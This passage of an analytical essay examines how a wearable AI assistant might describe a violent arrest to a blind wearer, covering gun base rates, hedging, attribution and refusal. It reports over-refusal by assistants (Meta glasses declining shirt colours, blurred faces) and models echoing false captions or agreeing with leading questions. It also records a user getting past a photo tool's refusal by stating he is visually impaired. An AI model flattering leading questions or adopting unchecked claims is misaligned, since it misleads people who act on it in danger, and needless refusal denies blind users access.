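False alarms also rose, but more slowly than correct warnings. Excluding matters of opinion, participants were right in 78 percent of their objections to single descriptions and 88 percent of their objections with the summary.

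The software could compare a few models' answers and speak only the part they share, since a wearer has no time to listen to several descriptions of a struggle. If two answers are "phone" and one is "gun", the assistant would say "something in his hand". This takes extra computing and perhaps extra time, and it fails when all the models make the same mistake.

### The dark object at 17 seconds

In the invented street scene, a dark object shows in a hand for half a second. Suppose that 5 percent of such objects are guns, and that the model flags 90 percent of guns and 10 percent of other objects as guns. These figures are made up, but they show how a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. For 1,000 objects:

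| | Flagged as a gun | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Other objects | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The model is right about 900 of the 1,000 objects, but only 45 of the 140 objects it flags as guns are guns, or 32 percent. Guns are so much rarer than phones and wallets that even a small error rate on ordinary objects produces more false flags than correct ones, despite the model's high success rate on guns.

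How often a flag is right depends heavily on the assumed share of objects that are guns. If 1 percent were guns, a flag would be right 8 percent of the time. If 30 percent were, it would be right 79 percent of the time. Someone shouted "gun" two seconds earlier, which is a reason to assume a higher share, though that person may have misread the same object.

The assistant could respond to a flag in three ways:

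| Response | If it is a gun (45 flags in 140) | If it isn't (95 flags in 140) |
|---|---|---|
| "He has a gun" | The wearer gets the clearest warning | The wearer may flee into traffic or repeat the claim, and people may treat the man as armed |
| "Something dark in his hand, I can't tell what" | The wearer gets a weaker warning but can still move away | The wearer may worry for nothing, and the man is at much less risk |
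| Silence | The wearer gets no warning | The man is safe from the assistant's error, but a blind wearer doesn't know there was an object |

Saying that a man "might" have a gun can still put him at serious risk. In *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, 306 serving officers faced an ambiguously armed man in a firearms simulator after hearing a radio message about him. Inlander's *Study* reports that when the message said he might have a gun, 62 percent shot him, although he pulled out a phone. When it said he appeared to be holding a phone, 6 percent shot him. An assistant's guess could have the same effect if an officer is wearing the glasses or a bystander passes the guess on to one.

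At these odds, 95 men are holding something else for every 45 holding guns, so saying "gun" instead of "something dark" makes sense only if the extra protection for a wearer near a real gun is worth more than about twice the harm to a man without one. The extra protection is probably modest, since a wearer can back away after hearing either phrase, but the man could be killed. "Something dark" is also better than silence, because it does him little harm and gives the wearer something to act on. If flags were right 79 percent of the time, "maybe a gun" would be much easier to defend.

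When the model doesn't flag a gun, the assistant can say "I can't see a gun" but shouldn't say "he's unarmed." Five of the 860 objects that the model didn't flag are guns, and a man can have a gun at his hip, as Alex Pretti did.

### Speaking early and correcting aloud

Waiting for a second frame can make a flag much more reliable. If the assistant flags the object in both frames, and the errors are independent, the flag is right 81 percent of the time instead of 32. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a phone that looks like a gun in one frame may look like one in the next. At one frame a second, an object visible for half a second will never appear twice.

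Whether the assistant should wait before speaking depends on what it is unsure about. A blocked view may clear in a second. But by waiting, the assistant learns nothing about what happened before the camera was on, and rarely much about intention, so in those cases it might as well speak at once and say what it doesn't know.

Current systems speak too often. In *InteractionBench* (2026), the ones that timed their speech well rarely stayed silent when they should have. On its alert task, the model Qwen3-VL-8B scored 79.1 for timing but only 9.8 for silence. The scores also overstate how well slow models perform, because the video was paused until each answer was ready. When the researchers replayed the answers with their real delays, timing accuracy fell by up to 41.5 points. The measure used in *BLIP-Live* is meant to reward both timing and silence, by giving credit for early useful speech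 but not for constant talking.

An assistant that speaks early will sometimes have to correct itself. People do this often, usually by stopping mid-sentence and rephrasing, according to *Displaying epistemic stance through same-turn self-repair in Chinese civil courtroom interaction*. *Beyond Answering* (2026) describes a similar ability in MOSS-VL-Realtime, a system that can wait, keep talking or revise its response as new frames arrive.

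There seems to be no published test of whether a wearer would register the revision, but research on conversation offers a starting point. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* sets out three steps in any repair: the source of the trouble, a signal that something needs fixing, and the fix. "He's holding a phone" skips the first two, so a wearer who heard "he has a gun" five seconds earlier could reasonably conclude that the man has both. "Correction: not a gun, a phone" includes all three steps and takes under three seconds.

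A correction also has to sound different from an update. "He doesn't have a gun now" might mean that the assistant was wrong or that someone took the gun away. Pretti did have a gun, so the accurate update would have been "an agent has taken his gun". If the assistant had mistaken a phone for a gun, the honest correction would have been "I was wrong, it's a phone".

If it is noisy, the assistant could ask the wearer to signal that they heard the correction, or repeat it once the shouting stops. This matters most if the wearer has already told someone else about the gun. Even if the wearer hears the correction, the first version may stay in their memory.

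### When only one side gets the hedge

Suppose a man and an officer push each other, and the camera captures both pushes equally well. An assistant says, "The man pushed the officer. The officer appears to have pushed back." Each sentence could pass a check for accuracy, but together they present the man's push as a fact and the officer's as a possibility. Hedging only the man's push would instead bias the description in his favour. Uneven hedging is a separate kind of bias because it can remain after an assistant has removed every loaded word and unsupported claim.

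There is some evidence that models hedge unevenly in written answers. *Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (2025) asked models 23 questions about the human rights of each of many nationalities and peoples. Certain models hedged on as many as six of the 23 for some groups, although there were too few questions to establish a bias against any particular group. The study did not test descriptions of video, so it shows only that the amount of doubt models express can vary with who the subject is.

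An assistant can be right to express more doubt about one person's actions than another's. If it saw the man's push clearly but a van hid the officer's arm, it should sound surer about the man. But a worn camera records little of its wearer, so an honest assistant on an officer's glasses would routinely state the suspect's actions as fact and hedge the officer's. It helps to give the reason for the doubt, as in "He pushed the officer. I couldn't see what the officer's hands were doing." The listener then knows that the doubt comes from the camera's position and isn't a judgement about who is more believable.

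### Do hedges waste time in an emergency?

Someone near gunfire needs to move, and an assistant that starts with "it's possible that there may be" deserves the criticism. But a hedge doesn't have to be long. If the voice starts 0.4 seconds after the frame at 17 seconds, and each word takes 0.4 seconds, these sentences would end as follows:

| Sentence | Ends at |
|---|---|
| "Move back" | 18.2 seconds |
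| "Maybe a gun" | 18.6 seconds |
| "He has a gun" | 19.0 seconds |
| "Something dark in his hand" | 19.4 seconds |
| "Something dark in his hand, I can't tell what" | 21.0 seconds |

"Maybe a gun" is shorter than "he has a gun". The bangs come at 19 seconds, which is too soon for the full description, but its first five words already avoid calling the object a gun. In the puzzle experiment, hedged messages were only about one word longer than their unhedged versions.

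A better objection is that people may respond less to a hedged warning, and in danger even a brief hesitation could be fatal. Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which hedges such as "I'm not sure" made people less likely to accept an AI's answers but did not make their decisions more accurate.

The assistant can avoid much of this problem by separating the advice from the claim. It can say "Move back" firmly even when it has no idea what the object is, because moving back is sensible if there's a fair chance of a gun and does little harm if there isn't. The advice also makes no accusation. But a blind wearer needs to know which way is back and whether there is a kerb, and a wearer who hears the warning for every phone will stop listening. In research reviewed by Poelitz and colleagues, the accuracy people observed affected whether they accepted an AI's advice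 more than the confidence it stated. After the bangs, the assistant can say "Two bangs, get down" in two seconds without saying who fired.

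## How can one side's account enter the narration?

Some of what an assistant says near an arrest will come from what people say rather than what its camera records. For example, an officer shouts "stop resisting", the model processes the shout along with the video, and the assistant tells the wearer "he's resisting" in the same calm voice it used to describe the street. Laundering an account means restating one side's claim without its source, so that it sounds like the assistant's own observation. The claim may well be true, but the wearer can't tell that it came from someone with a stake in the dispute.

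One side's claim can easily become the assistant's own statement because the model receives camera frames, speech, signs, search results and the wearer's question as one long input, and continues it with whatever words are likely. After someone shouts "stop resisting", "He's resisting" is a likely sentence, and it's shorter than one that names the speaker.

### Shouts on the scene

The order "Stop resisting" implies that the person is resisting. Officers may shout it at someone who is fighting them, but they also give orders that people can't obey. In Memphis in 2023, officers told Tyre Nichols to show his hands while they were holding his hands. A bystander's account can also imply more than is known. A camera can show that a man was filming, but "He was only filming" also claims that he did nothing else.

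Spoken claims can cause a model to misidentify other sounds in the same recording. Wang, Li and Yoshino (2026), in *One Waveform, Two Stories*, combined recordings of everyday sounds with a synthetic voice that described them correctly or incorrectly. For example, a dog might bark while the voice talked about a siren. Five open models then picked the real sound from a list. Their accuracy was 24.8 to 46.5 percentage points lower when the voice was wrong than when it was right.

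In another task, the models heard two sounds in sequence, then a voice stating their order. A false statement still misled them, although it came after the sounds and could not have masked them. This resembles second 40 of the invented scene, when an officer describes something that has already happened. Telling the models to rely on the background sounds sometimes helped. In other cases, they stopped giving the voice's answer but were no better at identifying the sounds.

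Speech can also affect what a model reports about pictures, according to *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026). But with sounds other than speech, models tend to rely more on the picture. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) found that open models often described sounds that would fit the picture instead of those in the recording. A shout of "gun" could therefore change how a model describes a hand, and the sight of drawn guns could lead it to report two bangs as two shots. No one seems to have tested either combination with footage of an arrest.

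If Google's glasses filter out other people's speech, as reported, most shouts will never reach the model, and nearly all the speech it receives will be the wearer's.

### Captions and signs

A worn camera picks up a lot of writing, such as placards, "POLICE" on a vest, or the caption on a video shown on someone's phone. Even the word on the vest is a claim about who the wearer is, though it is usually true.

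In *VisualTrust*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how far a false caption can override a video. They prepared 5,063 cases, each with three versions of the same video: one without the test caption, one with an accurate caption, and one with a caption that changed a single fact. No caption covered the evidence. Across 11 models, average accuracy was 90.1 percent without the caption, 98.5 percent with the accurate one and 51.9 percent with the false one.

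The false captions didn't just confuse the models. Of the answers that were right without a caption, 42.8 percent switched to the one the false caption supported, and only 0.6 percent switched to some other wrong answer. The rate depended heavily on the kind of fact:

| What the false caption changed | Example | Correct answers that switched to the caption's version |
|---|---|---|
| Whether something happened, or how it ended | "Succeeds" becomes "fails" | 72.1% |
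| The cause | "Pushed by hand" becomes "driven by a motor" | 57.5% |
| Who did what to whom | "Boy pulls girl" becomes "girl pulls boy" | 49.3% |
| The action | "Walking" becomes "running" | 46.7% |
| Something visible, such as colour | "Red clothing" becomes "blue clothing" | 27.5% |
| Order or timing | "Before" becomes "after" | 26.2% |

The top three rows cover things people also argue about after an arrest. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall, but it still changed its answer on 23.4 percent of the questions it had first answered correctly. The captions were graphics laid over the video, like those on TikTok, so the results apply most directly to a wearer watching a clip. Models may handle a placard differently because it is part of the scene.

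Mentioning the conflicting evidence often didn't keep a model from adopting the caption's answer. Zhu and colleagues read samples of the reasoning that three models wrote before answering. When a model switched to the caption's answer and its reasoning mentioned the conflicting evidence, the reasoning explained that evidence away 86 percent of the time.

Asking a model to review its own answer raised accuracy by only a few points. A multi-pass method worked much better. The model first checks for conflicts between the caption and the video, then decides what to blank out, and then answers afresh without being told about the conflict. For three leading models given false captions, this raised accuracy from 47.2–64.0 percent to 81.8–85.2 percent. Running two or three passes for every question is probably too slow for the first sentence about a struggle, but reasonable for a follow-up question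 a minute later.

### What a search brings back

Search matters little in the first minute of an event, because nobody has published anything about it yet. It matters more when a wearer arrives an hour into a protest and asks what happened. By then the assistant may find a police statement, several news stories that repeat it, and a viral clip with an angry caption.

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, tested what models do when a written description contradicts a picture. They took questions for which the picture alone led to one answer and the text alone to another. The text preference ratio is the share of the text's answers among all the answers that matched either source:

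text preference ratio = text answers / (text answers + picture answers)

With false text about everyday photographs, the ratio was 9.6 percent for Claude Sonnet, 27.1 percent for GPT-4o and 85.5 percent for the small open model LLaVA-NeXT-7B. These are old models, and the best was fairly resistant to the false text, but all three models' instructions included a warning that the text might be wrong. In a separate test with Qwen2-VL-7B, replacing "focus on the text" with "focus on the image" reduced the average ratio only from 16.8 to 14.2 percent.

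In the same study, Phi-3.5 relied more on the text when it came before the picture, so it may be safer to give a model the camera frames before the search results. Further training helped far more than instructions did. After training on 1,000 examples, some with misleading text, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on falsely described pictures rose from 28.7 to 71.3 percent.

Chatbots that search the web already make this kind of mistake with news. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tests ten leading chatbots on known false claims. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of answers that repeated the claim rose from 18 to 35 percent, while refusals fell from 31 percent to zero, according to The Decoder. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the increase to web access and to developers making the chatbots more willing to answer. NewsGuard asks about falsehoods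 already circulating, so 35 percent is not the error rate for ordinary questions, but such falsehoods are common in the first hours of a violent event.

During the conflict between Israel and Iran in June 2025, NewsGuard found that six of 11 chatbots repeated as fact a false claim that flight data showed China sending military aid to Iran. Such claims had first appeared six days earlier. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several models had given it misinformation about wars, AI-generated images and other subjects, both before and after it published articles on the claims. Publishing a correction online therefore doesn't reliably correct chatbots' answers.

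Some errors concern what a video shows. After gunmen attacked a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025, the chatbot Grok described footage of a bystander disarming one of them as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree, according to Gizmodo. Grok also falsely claimed that a Metropolitan Police video of a Unite the Kingdom protest was fake, and the claim received two million views, according to Newswav's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news*. That error discredited the police, so laundering doesn't always favour the authorities.

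AI assistants also leave out sources when they answer ordinary news questions. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. According to DW, the German broadcaster, which took part, 31 percent of the answers had serious sourcing problems and 20 percent had major factual errors. Those assistants had published articles to cite, but a live assistant may have to attribute a claim to an unidentified voice in a crowd, which is harder.

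### The wearer's own question

A frightened wearer might ask, "Why did he hit the officer?" If the model has no image of him hitting the officer, its response should begin with that fact, which many models leave out.

In *Senses Wide Shut*, Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026) put false details into questions about 500 film clips. One question mentioned a man in a blue shirt when his shirt was maroon, then asked about something else. The answer options included "the visual detail in the question is incorrect" and an equivalent for audio. Seven of the eight open models chose the correct option for at most 16.2 percent of the false visual details and at most 6.6 percent of the false audio details.

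Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 94.0 percent of the false visual details but only 48.6 percent of the false audio ones. It answered only half of the ordinary questions correctly, partly because it rejected true details. A wearable assistant that did this would keep telling a blind wearer they were wrong about things they had heard correctly.

The open models' internal activity seems to have contained information that was missing from their answers. A simple classifier using one model's internal activity could tell false visual details from true ones 86 percent of the time. Some of that accuracy came from the wording of the questions, since a classifier with only the text managed 73 percent. When the researchers used the internal signal to help select the models' answers, the models got better at rejecting false details. This suggests that part of the problem could be fixed without better cameras.

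Models are more likely to accept a claim when the speaker sounds confident. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models first-person videos of everyday activities. In each prompt, a speaker claimed to be a video expert, described the clip falsely and asked whether the description was true. Some descriptions swapped the order of events, and others reversed an action, such as pouring milk into a bowl instead of out of it. All but one of the models scored below 50 percent, the level of random guessing. When the prompts were assertive, replacing the video with random noise barely changed the answers.

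Few wearers will claim to be video experts, but they might easily ask leading questions. An officer wearing the glasses might say "He's going for my gun, isn't he?", and a demonstrator might say "They're beating him for nothing, right?" If the assistant agrees with both, each will believe that an independent observer has backed them up. An answer such as "I can see his hand near your belt, but I can't tell what he's reaching for" gives the officer useful information without confirming that the man is going for the gun.

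### Habits learned from the news

A model's description can favour one side even when nobody nearby has said anything, because the model learned to describe scenes from text that people wrote. Much of the news about police violence relies on official sources. In Ziems and Yang's study, most articles about police killings included what an official source said, in both liberal and conservative outlets. A model trained on such stories could plausibly learn that "suspect" and "resisting" usually come after "officers". Nobody seems to have traced a model's description of an arrest back to such stories, so this remains a hypothesis.

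Some evidence suggests that models describe protests according to learned habits. The GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, informally tested several models that it did not name. They tended to describe protests against LGBTQ rights as protests in favour of them. One model labelled video of Iranian forces attacking women's rights demonstrators as "supporting women's rights". GDELT blames developers' efforts to remove bias, but couldn't confirm this without access to the models' training. Whatever the cause, the models defaulted to a familiar kind of protest, and in the Iranian case this hid the crackdown.

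State influence may also bring one side's account into the narration. NewsGuard's *August AI Risk Briefing* reports that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims related to China 53 percent of the time. The cause could be their training text, rules their developers added, or both.

The framing of a picture can also affect how a model describes its subject. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Input and Its Framing Undermine the Stability of Attribute-based Descriptions*, asked seven models to describe breeds of pets and types of food in general, while showing them a photograph of one example. Some photographs were close views and others showed more of the surroundings. The type of photograph significantly changed the models' descriptive words in 41.4 percent of comparisons for pets and 71.4 percent for food, although the models had recognised every subject correctly. Pets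 and food are very different from a confrontation with police, so this only suggests that a close view of a man's face and a wide view of the crowd around him might lead to different adjectives.

An account the assistant has learned from many news stories is the hardest to keep out of the narration, because there is no specific shout or caption to attribute it to. When an officer shouts a claim at the scene, the assistant can attribute it by saying "an officer says".

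### How much weight should an official account get?

The best argument for giving an official account extra weight is that officials often know things a camera can't pick up. They may have a warrant, a recording of an earlier emergency call, or a weapon recovered after a struggle. Their early accounts are also sometimes right when people doubt them. For example, the Minneapolis police were right about who fired first when they killed Dolal Idd.

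Officials can also face consequences for lying. The immigration agent who shot Julio Sosa Celis is under indictment for false statements, while someone who anonymously posts an invented story will probably never have to answer for it. But this is a much stronger reason to trust a statement to investigators than a press release or a shout in the street. The consequences also come late. The agent was indicted months after prosecutors had acted on his story.

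The authorities are a party to the dispute when their own use of force is in question. They tend to speak first, because they have press officers and the people they arrested may be in a cell or a hospital. The police statement about George Floyd's death, for example, was the only official version for hours. If ten outlets copy one police statement, a search appears to return ten sources that agree.

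The experiments don't show that models consistently defer to authority. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, took 920 questions about pictures that all 11 of their models had answered correctly, then sent each model a message arguing for a wrong answer. Some messages just insisted, while others claimed expertise in analysing images. The table shows how often models kept the right answer:

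| Model | After plain insistence | After a claim of expertise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.4% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.3% | 16.6% |
| Average of all 11 | 50.9% | 51.3% |

On average, claiming expertise was no more persuasive than insisting, but the results varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, gave way to the supposed expert far more often. None of the messages came from a police officer, so a developer would have to test the effect of an officer's claims separately.

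A claim can gain authority as people pass it on. In 2009 a woman in Cambridge, Massachusetts, called 911 about two men forcing a front door. She told the call-taker that they might live there. The dispatcher sent officers to a possible break-in without telling them this, and an officer arrested the Harvard professor Henry Louis Gates at his own home. Gillooly (2020), who analysed the call, recommends training call-takers to preserve a caller's uncertainty.

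The effect can persist after officers arrive and can see for themselves. In later work by Gillooly, quoted by the Council on Criminal Justice (2024), officers at the scene were about 42 percentage points more likely to rate calls about mental health or assaults in public as high priority if the dispatch centre had done so. Paul Taylor's simulator experiment, *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, is stronger evidence of cause and effect because he assigned the radio messages at random. A wrong message led many more officers to shoot a man holding a phone.

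Like the dispatcher, a wearable assistant passes on a claim to someone who may have to act within seconds and may assume the claim has already been checked.

It makes sense for an assistant to consider what an official knows when deciding whether to pass on a claim, but it should always name the source. A police claim to have recovered a gun is useful news, and the assistant should report it as "Police say they've recovered a gun." For any source, official or not, the assistant can ask what the person could know that the camera missed and what might lead them to get it wrong.

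| Who is speaking | What they may know | What might lead them to get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An officer | Warrants, radio calls, how hard someone pulled | May need to justify the force |
| A witness | What happened before the camera was on | May have seen only part of it |
| An activist | How earlier protests or arrests went | May want to discredit the police |
| The wearer | What they saw, heard or felt | May be frightened or involved |

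Activists' accounts deserve the same scrutiny as officers' accounts. An activist who has filmed every arrest on a street that month may know more about the street than an officer who has just arrived.

### Who said it, when, and does the camera show it?

An assistant can avoid most laundering by giving three pieces of information with a disputed claim: who said it, when they said it, and whether the camera shows it. In the invented scene, it would apply to three moments:

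| Seconds | Laundered | Attributed | What the camera adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | "There's a gun" | "Someone shouted 'gun'" | Nothing yet |
| 25 | "They grabbed him just for filming" | "People are shouting that he was only filming" | "I saw him filming earlier" |
| 40 | "He reached for a weapon" | "An officer says he reached for a weapon" | "I saw something dark in a hand, but not whose" |

At 15 seconds, attribution adds no time, because both sentences have three words. With the same delay and speaking pace as in the earlier examples, either one ends at 16.6 seconds. The assistant should not add "I can't see one", because those words would run until 18.2 seconds and the dark object appears at 17. It should wait to describe what it sees until it has something to report.

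At 25 seconds, the camera footage shows that the man was filming when the officers approached. The assistant can't confirm that he did nothing else, so it shouldn't say "that's right" to the whole claim.

By 40 seconds, 21 seconds after the bangs, the assistant has time to mention when the officer made his statement. The timing matters because a shout of "gun" before the bangs could have been a warning, whereas an explanation afterwards might be an honest report or an attempt to justify what happened. If the wearer later asks for a summary, the assistant could say, "Someone shouted 'gun' before the bangs. Afterwards, an officer said he'd reached for a weapon." Merging the two would suggest that the officer had seen the weapon and called it out in time.

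"I didn't see that" is a poor way to report what the camera shows, because it could mean either that the assistant had a clear view of empty hands or that somebody's back was in the way. The wearer needs to know which, because "I could see both his hands, and they were empty" contradicts an officer who says the man was holding something, while "I couldn't see his hands" doesn't.

The assistant also has to identify the speaker correctly, which current models often failed to do with the British police recordings. If it isn't sure who spoke, it should say "someone".

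The assistant can relay some official speech without evaluating it first. If an officer shouts at everyone to get back, the assistant should immediately say "police are telling people to move back". A blind wearer needs to know about the order even if it is unreasonable.

### Where attribution falls short

Attributing a claim to someone still repeats it. A wearer who hears "someone shouted 'gun'" will think of a gun, and may run or tell somebody else. At 15 seconds that risk is worth taking, because the claim could save the wearer's life. Repeating a stranger's shout that the man is a child abuser is much harder to defend, because it gives the wearer nothing to act on and could get the man hurt.

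Listeners can also remember a claim but forget where it came from. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) reviewed experiments in which people received a message along with a reason to distrust it, such as an unreliable source. Under some conditions, the message became more persuasive over time as the reason for distrust had less effect. The increase was larger when people learned the reason after the message. So "an officer says the man reached for a weapon" is probably better than "the man reached for a weapon, according to an officer". It's also safer because the listener still hears the source if a siren drowns out the end of the sentence.

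Putting two claims side by side can suggest that they are equally well supported. In Dixon and Clarke (2013), people who read a "balanced" news article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism, even though the scientific evidence overwhelmingly shows that they don't. An assistant would make the same mistake if it had a clear view of a phone but said "police say he was holding a gun, and witnesses say it was a phone." It should start with "he's holding a phone" and mention the police claim second, if at all. If the camera can't settle the matter, the assistant should say so. Otherwise, the wearer might assume that the truth lies somewhere between the two claims.

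Even the verb that introduces a statement can favour one side's account. "The officer explained that he reached for a weapon" treats the claim as true, while "bystanders claimed he was only filming" sounds sceptical. "Confirmed" and "admitted" are worse because they leave no room for the speaker to be wrong. "Says" is neutral enough to use for everyone.

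## When should the assistant say less, or refuse?

Naming the source of a dangerous claim doesn't make the claim harmless, so an assistant sometimes has good reason to leave things out. It can do this in several ways without refusing altogether. This table lists the options from least to most restrictive:

| Option | What the wearer gains | What the wearer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full description, with likely explanations | The most context, soonest | Accuracy, and the chance to listen to the street |
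| Observations only | Fewer guesses about motive and blame | Useful inferences, such as that a limp man may not be breathing |
| Safety information only (direction of danger, exits, possible gunshots) | Short warnings, with quiet in between | Any account of who did what |
| Description on request | Control over when the assistant speaks | Warnings about things the wearer doesn't know to ask about |
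| Delayed description | A better account, if later footage helps | The chance to act in time |
| Handing over to a human | Someone who can use judgement | Time while the call connects, and some privacy |
| Refusal | Protection from the assistant's mistakes | Everything the assistant could have described |

An assistant can combine these, for example by giving safety warnings at once and everything else on request.

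Whether an "observations only" rule is fair depends a lot on how strict it is. In their police video test, Mustafa and Husain told the general models not to guess anyone's age, gender, race, disability, mental state, intent or guilt. That suits a police record because a reviewer can watch the footage, but for a blind wearer, "an officer is holding a person down" leaves out something important if the person looks about ten years old.

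*Cripping AI* (2026) criticises visual tools for assuming that blind people should all receive the same objective description, and argues that the tools should support the ways blind people already make sense of their surroundings. Someone who can hear an argument on their left may want to know only what people's hands are doing. This is a good reason to let wearers choose a level of detail in advance, since nobody will want to change settings during a struggle.

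Delaying a description is less useful than it sounds. For the British recordings of a stabbing victim in handcuffs, an assistant could have avoided calling him the attacker by waiting, or by immediately saying "officers are handcuffing a man."

### Reasons to say less

The systems tested on police video regularly reported events that the footage didn't support. Mustafa and Husain note that if such errors entered official records, they could attribute aggression to a suspect who showed none, force to an officer who used none, or someone else's words to a witness. They propose that a person check every output before anyone uses it in a record. No one can check a live assistant's description before the wearer hears it, and the wearer may act on it immediately. If the assistant wrongly tells an officer that a man is armed, the officer could kill him.

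This is a strong argument against guessing but a weaker one against speaking at all, because a blind wearer who distrusts the AI can't watch the video instead.

Accurate speech can also be dangerous if it drowns out other sounds. Blind pedestrians use their hearing to follow traffic and other people, and near an arrest they also need to hear orders. One blind man told researchers that he was halfway across a road, listening to the traffic, when a stranger grabbed his arm and broke his concentration. An assistant that talks too much could also break a user's concentration.

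The assistant should also limit graphic detail, because a wearer can't avoid hearing a description the way a sighted bystander can look away from a wound. It can say "he's badly hurt" and give details if the wearer asks. It should be more specific if the wearer is giving first aid, because they need to know where the bleeding is.

An assistant could also draw its wearer into danger by asking for a better camera angle. That request is useful for reading a menu, but near violence the assistant should accept a poor view and say that its view is poor.

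### What silence costs

Blind people have asked for this kind of information. *Is Someone There?* (Branham, Abdolrahmani and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 58 blind and low-vision people and interviewed ten blind people about what they wanted to know about others nearby. All ten interviewees described times when someone had threatened their safety, and most raised the subject before the researchers asked. They wanted to know whether a passer-by had a weapon, and whether someone who sounded like an official had a uniform or badge. One woman had let a man guide her through a train station because she thought he worked there, until another man ran out from behind the counter to stop him.

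Another participant heard someone in a supermarket shout "He's got a gun!" He wanted to leave but couldn't tell how serious the threat was, and thought other people's expressions might have helped. An assistant that only repeated the shout would have added nothing, because he had already heard it and needed to know what people could see.

The study was small, and its survey focused on face recognition, so it can't show how many blind people would want live narration of an arrest. Some requests were risky. One participant wanted to know about tattoos and hoodies so that she could judge strangers' intentions. An assistant can mention a hoodie without suggesting that the wearer is dangerous.

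Blind people also go to protests by choice. In *Disabled People are Also Protesting*, Girma (2025) describes how she plans for protests as a Deafblind person, including finding a seat or table for her Braille computer. The disability rights organisation DREDF and its partners discussed disabled people's right to protest in *No Protest Without Us* (2024). If an assistant stops describing a demonstration when arrests begin, its blind wearer loses access to events that sighted protesters can still see.

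If the assistant stays silent, the wearer will still hear people nearby, and the loudest of them may provide the only account. In the invented scene, that could be whoever shouts "gun", the bystanders or the officer. The assistant would also withhold the one relevant thing it saw clearly, that the man was filming when the officers approached.

Refusing to describe violence only when police are involved would be a political choice, even if the developer did it to avoid lawsuits. The assistant would describe two men in football shirts holding a third man on the ground, but not two men in uniform doing the same. This would hide the authorities' actions from blind people while sighted people could watch. It would also hide attacks on officers.

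A wrong description of police violence may do unusual harm, by starting a panic or ruining an innocent officer's reputation. Careful wording reduces that risk and withholds much less from the wearer than refusing to describe the violence would. A rule against describing any violence would be more even-handed in theory, but it would often apply to police because using force is part of their job. It makes more sense to decide how much to say based on how clearly the assistant can see and how urgently the wearer needs to know, regardless of who is wearing a uniform.

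### What human interpreters will and won't do

Aira connects blind people to paid visual interpreters, who describe what a phone or glasses camera shows. According to Aira (2024), the interpreters pass a background check, sign a non-disclosure agreement and train extensively in how blind people get around.

Aira's *Our Terms of Service* (2021) says that an interpreter "cannot and will not" tell a user whether a situation is safe, because the interpreter isn't there. Interpreters can tell a user the colour of a traffic light, but not whether it is safe to cross. While the user is crossing, interpreters stay quiet unless the user asks for something, and then they answer briefly. Syracuse University's *What is Aira?* gives the same rules to people who use the service on its campus.

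This is a good model for an AI assistant, with one change. The assistant should never say "you're safe here", because it could easily have missed something. But it should still be willing to say "move back", since a false warning usually does much less harm than false reassurance.

Be My Eyes, which relies on volunteers, is stricter. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) prohibits using the service in emergencies or for any critical purpose that could affect the user's health or safety. Users also agree not to transmit violent images. The *Community guidelines* list use in "dangerous or emergency situations" as a reportable violation. A blind person who called a volunteer during a violent arrest could therefore break several rules. In a summary of its terms, Be My Eyes tells people in an emergency to call an emergency responder instead of a volunteer who may be thousands of miles away.

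That advice is sensible in a fire but less helpful to someone who is frightened of what police officers are doing, since the emergency number may connect them to the same police force. The safety advice in both companies' terms concentrates on traffic, mobility aids and, for Be My Eyes, medical problems, and doesn't discuss encounters with police.

A human helper can also create new risks. One of the women Branham and colleagues interviewed ended a Be My Eyes call after the helper asked where she was and offered to come over, and she never used the app again. A helper who joins after the bangs also can't describe what led up to them.

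Handing over to a human is most useful once the immediate danger has passed, when that person could help the wearer find a way home or look for a companion in the crowd. During the struggle, the assistant should keep giving warnings while the call connects, and should tell the wearer if the service's rules exclude emergencies.

### Describing people without identifying them

Companies have withheld descriptions from blind people before, mainly to protect privacy. In 2023, while Be My Eyes was testing an AI tool based on GPT-4, OpenAI began blurring faces in users' pictures because it didn't want people to use the model for face recognition, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*.

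In *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), Be My Eyes called the loss "frustrating and disappointing" for its users. It said it was asking for the basic description a sighted person gets by looking, not for identification, which raises difficult legal questions. On the website of the charity Vision Ireland, David Redmond described "an extreme level of upset" among people who had suddenly lost a tool that had changed their lives. He also thought some of the reaction became irrational.

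Some blind early buyers of Meta's glasses had similar complaints. One said the assistant wouldn't give the colour of a person's shirt. Another sometimes got the same refusal when asking about the colour of houses, which shows how a privacy rule can block requests unrelated to privacy.

People find ways around such rules. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025) mentions a participant who had learned to tell an earlier photo tool that he was visually impaired, because otherwise it tended not to describe people. Relying on such statements is a poor safeguard, because a sighted stalker could say the same thing. It's also a nuisance for blind people, who shouldn't have to explain their disability during a violent event.

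An assistant at an arrest can describe what anyone nearby could see of a person, such as a green jacket or a raised arm, without identifying who they are. Naming the wrong person could expose them to threats, and naming the right one could help someone pursue a protester or an officer. In June 2026 Meta removed unreleased face-recognition code, known as NameTag, from its glasses app. It didn't say whether the feature had been meant for blind people, according to The Next Web.

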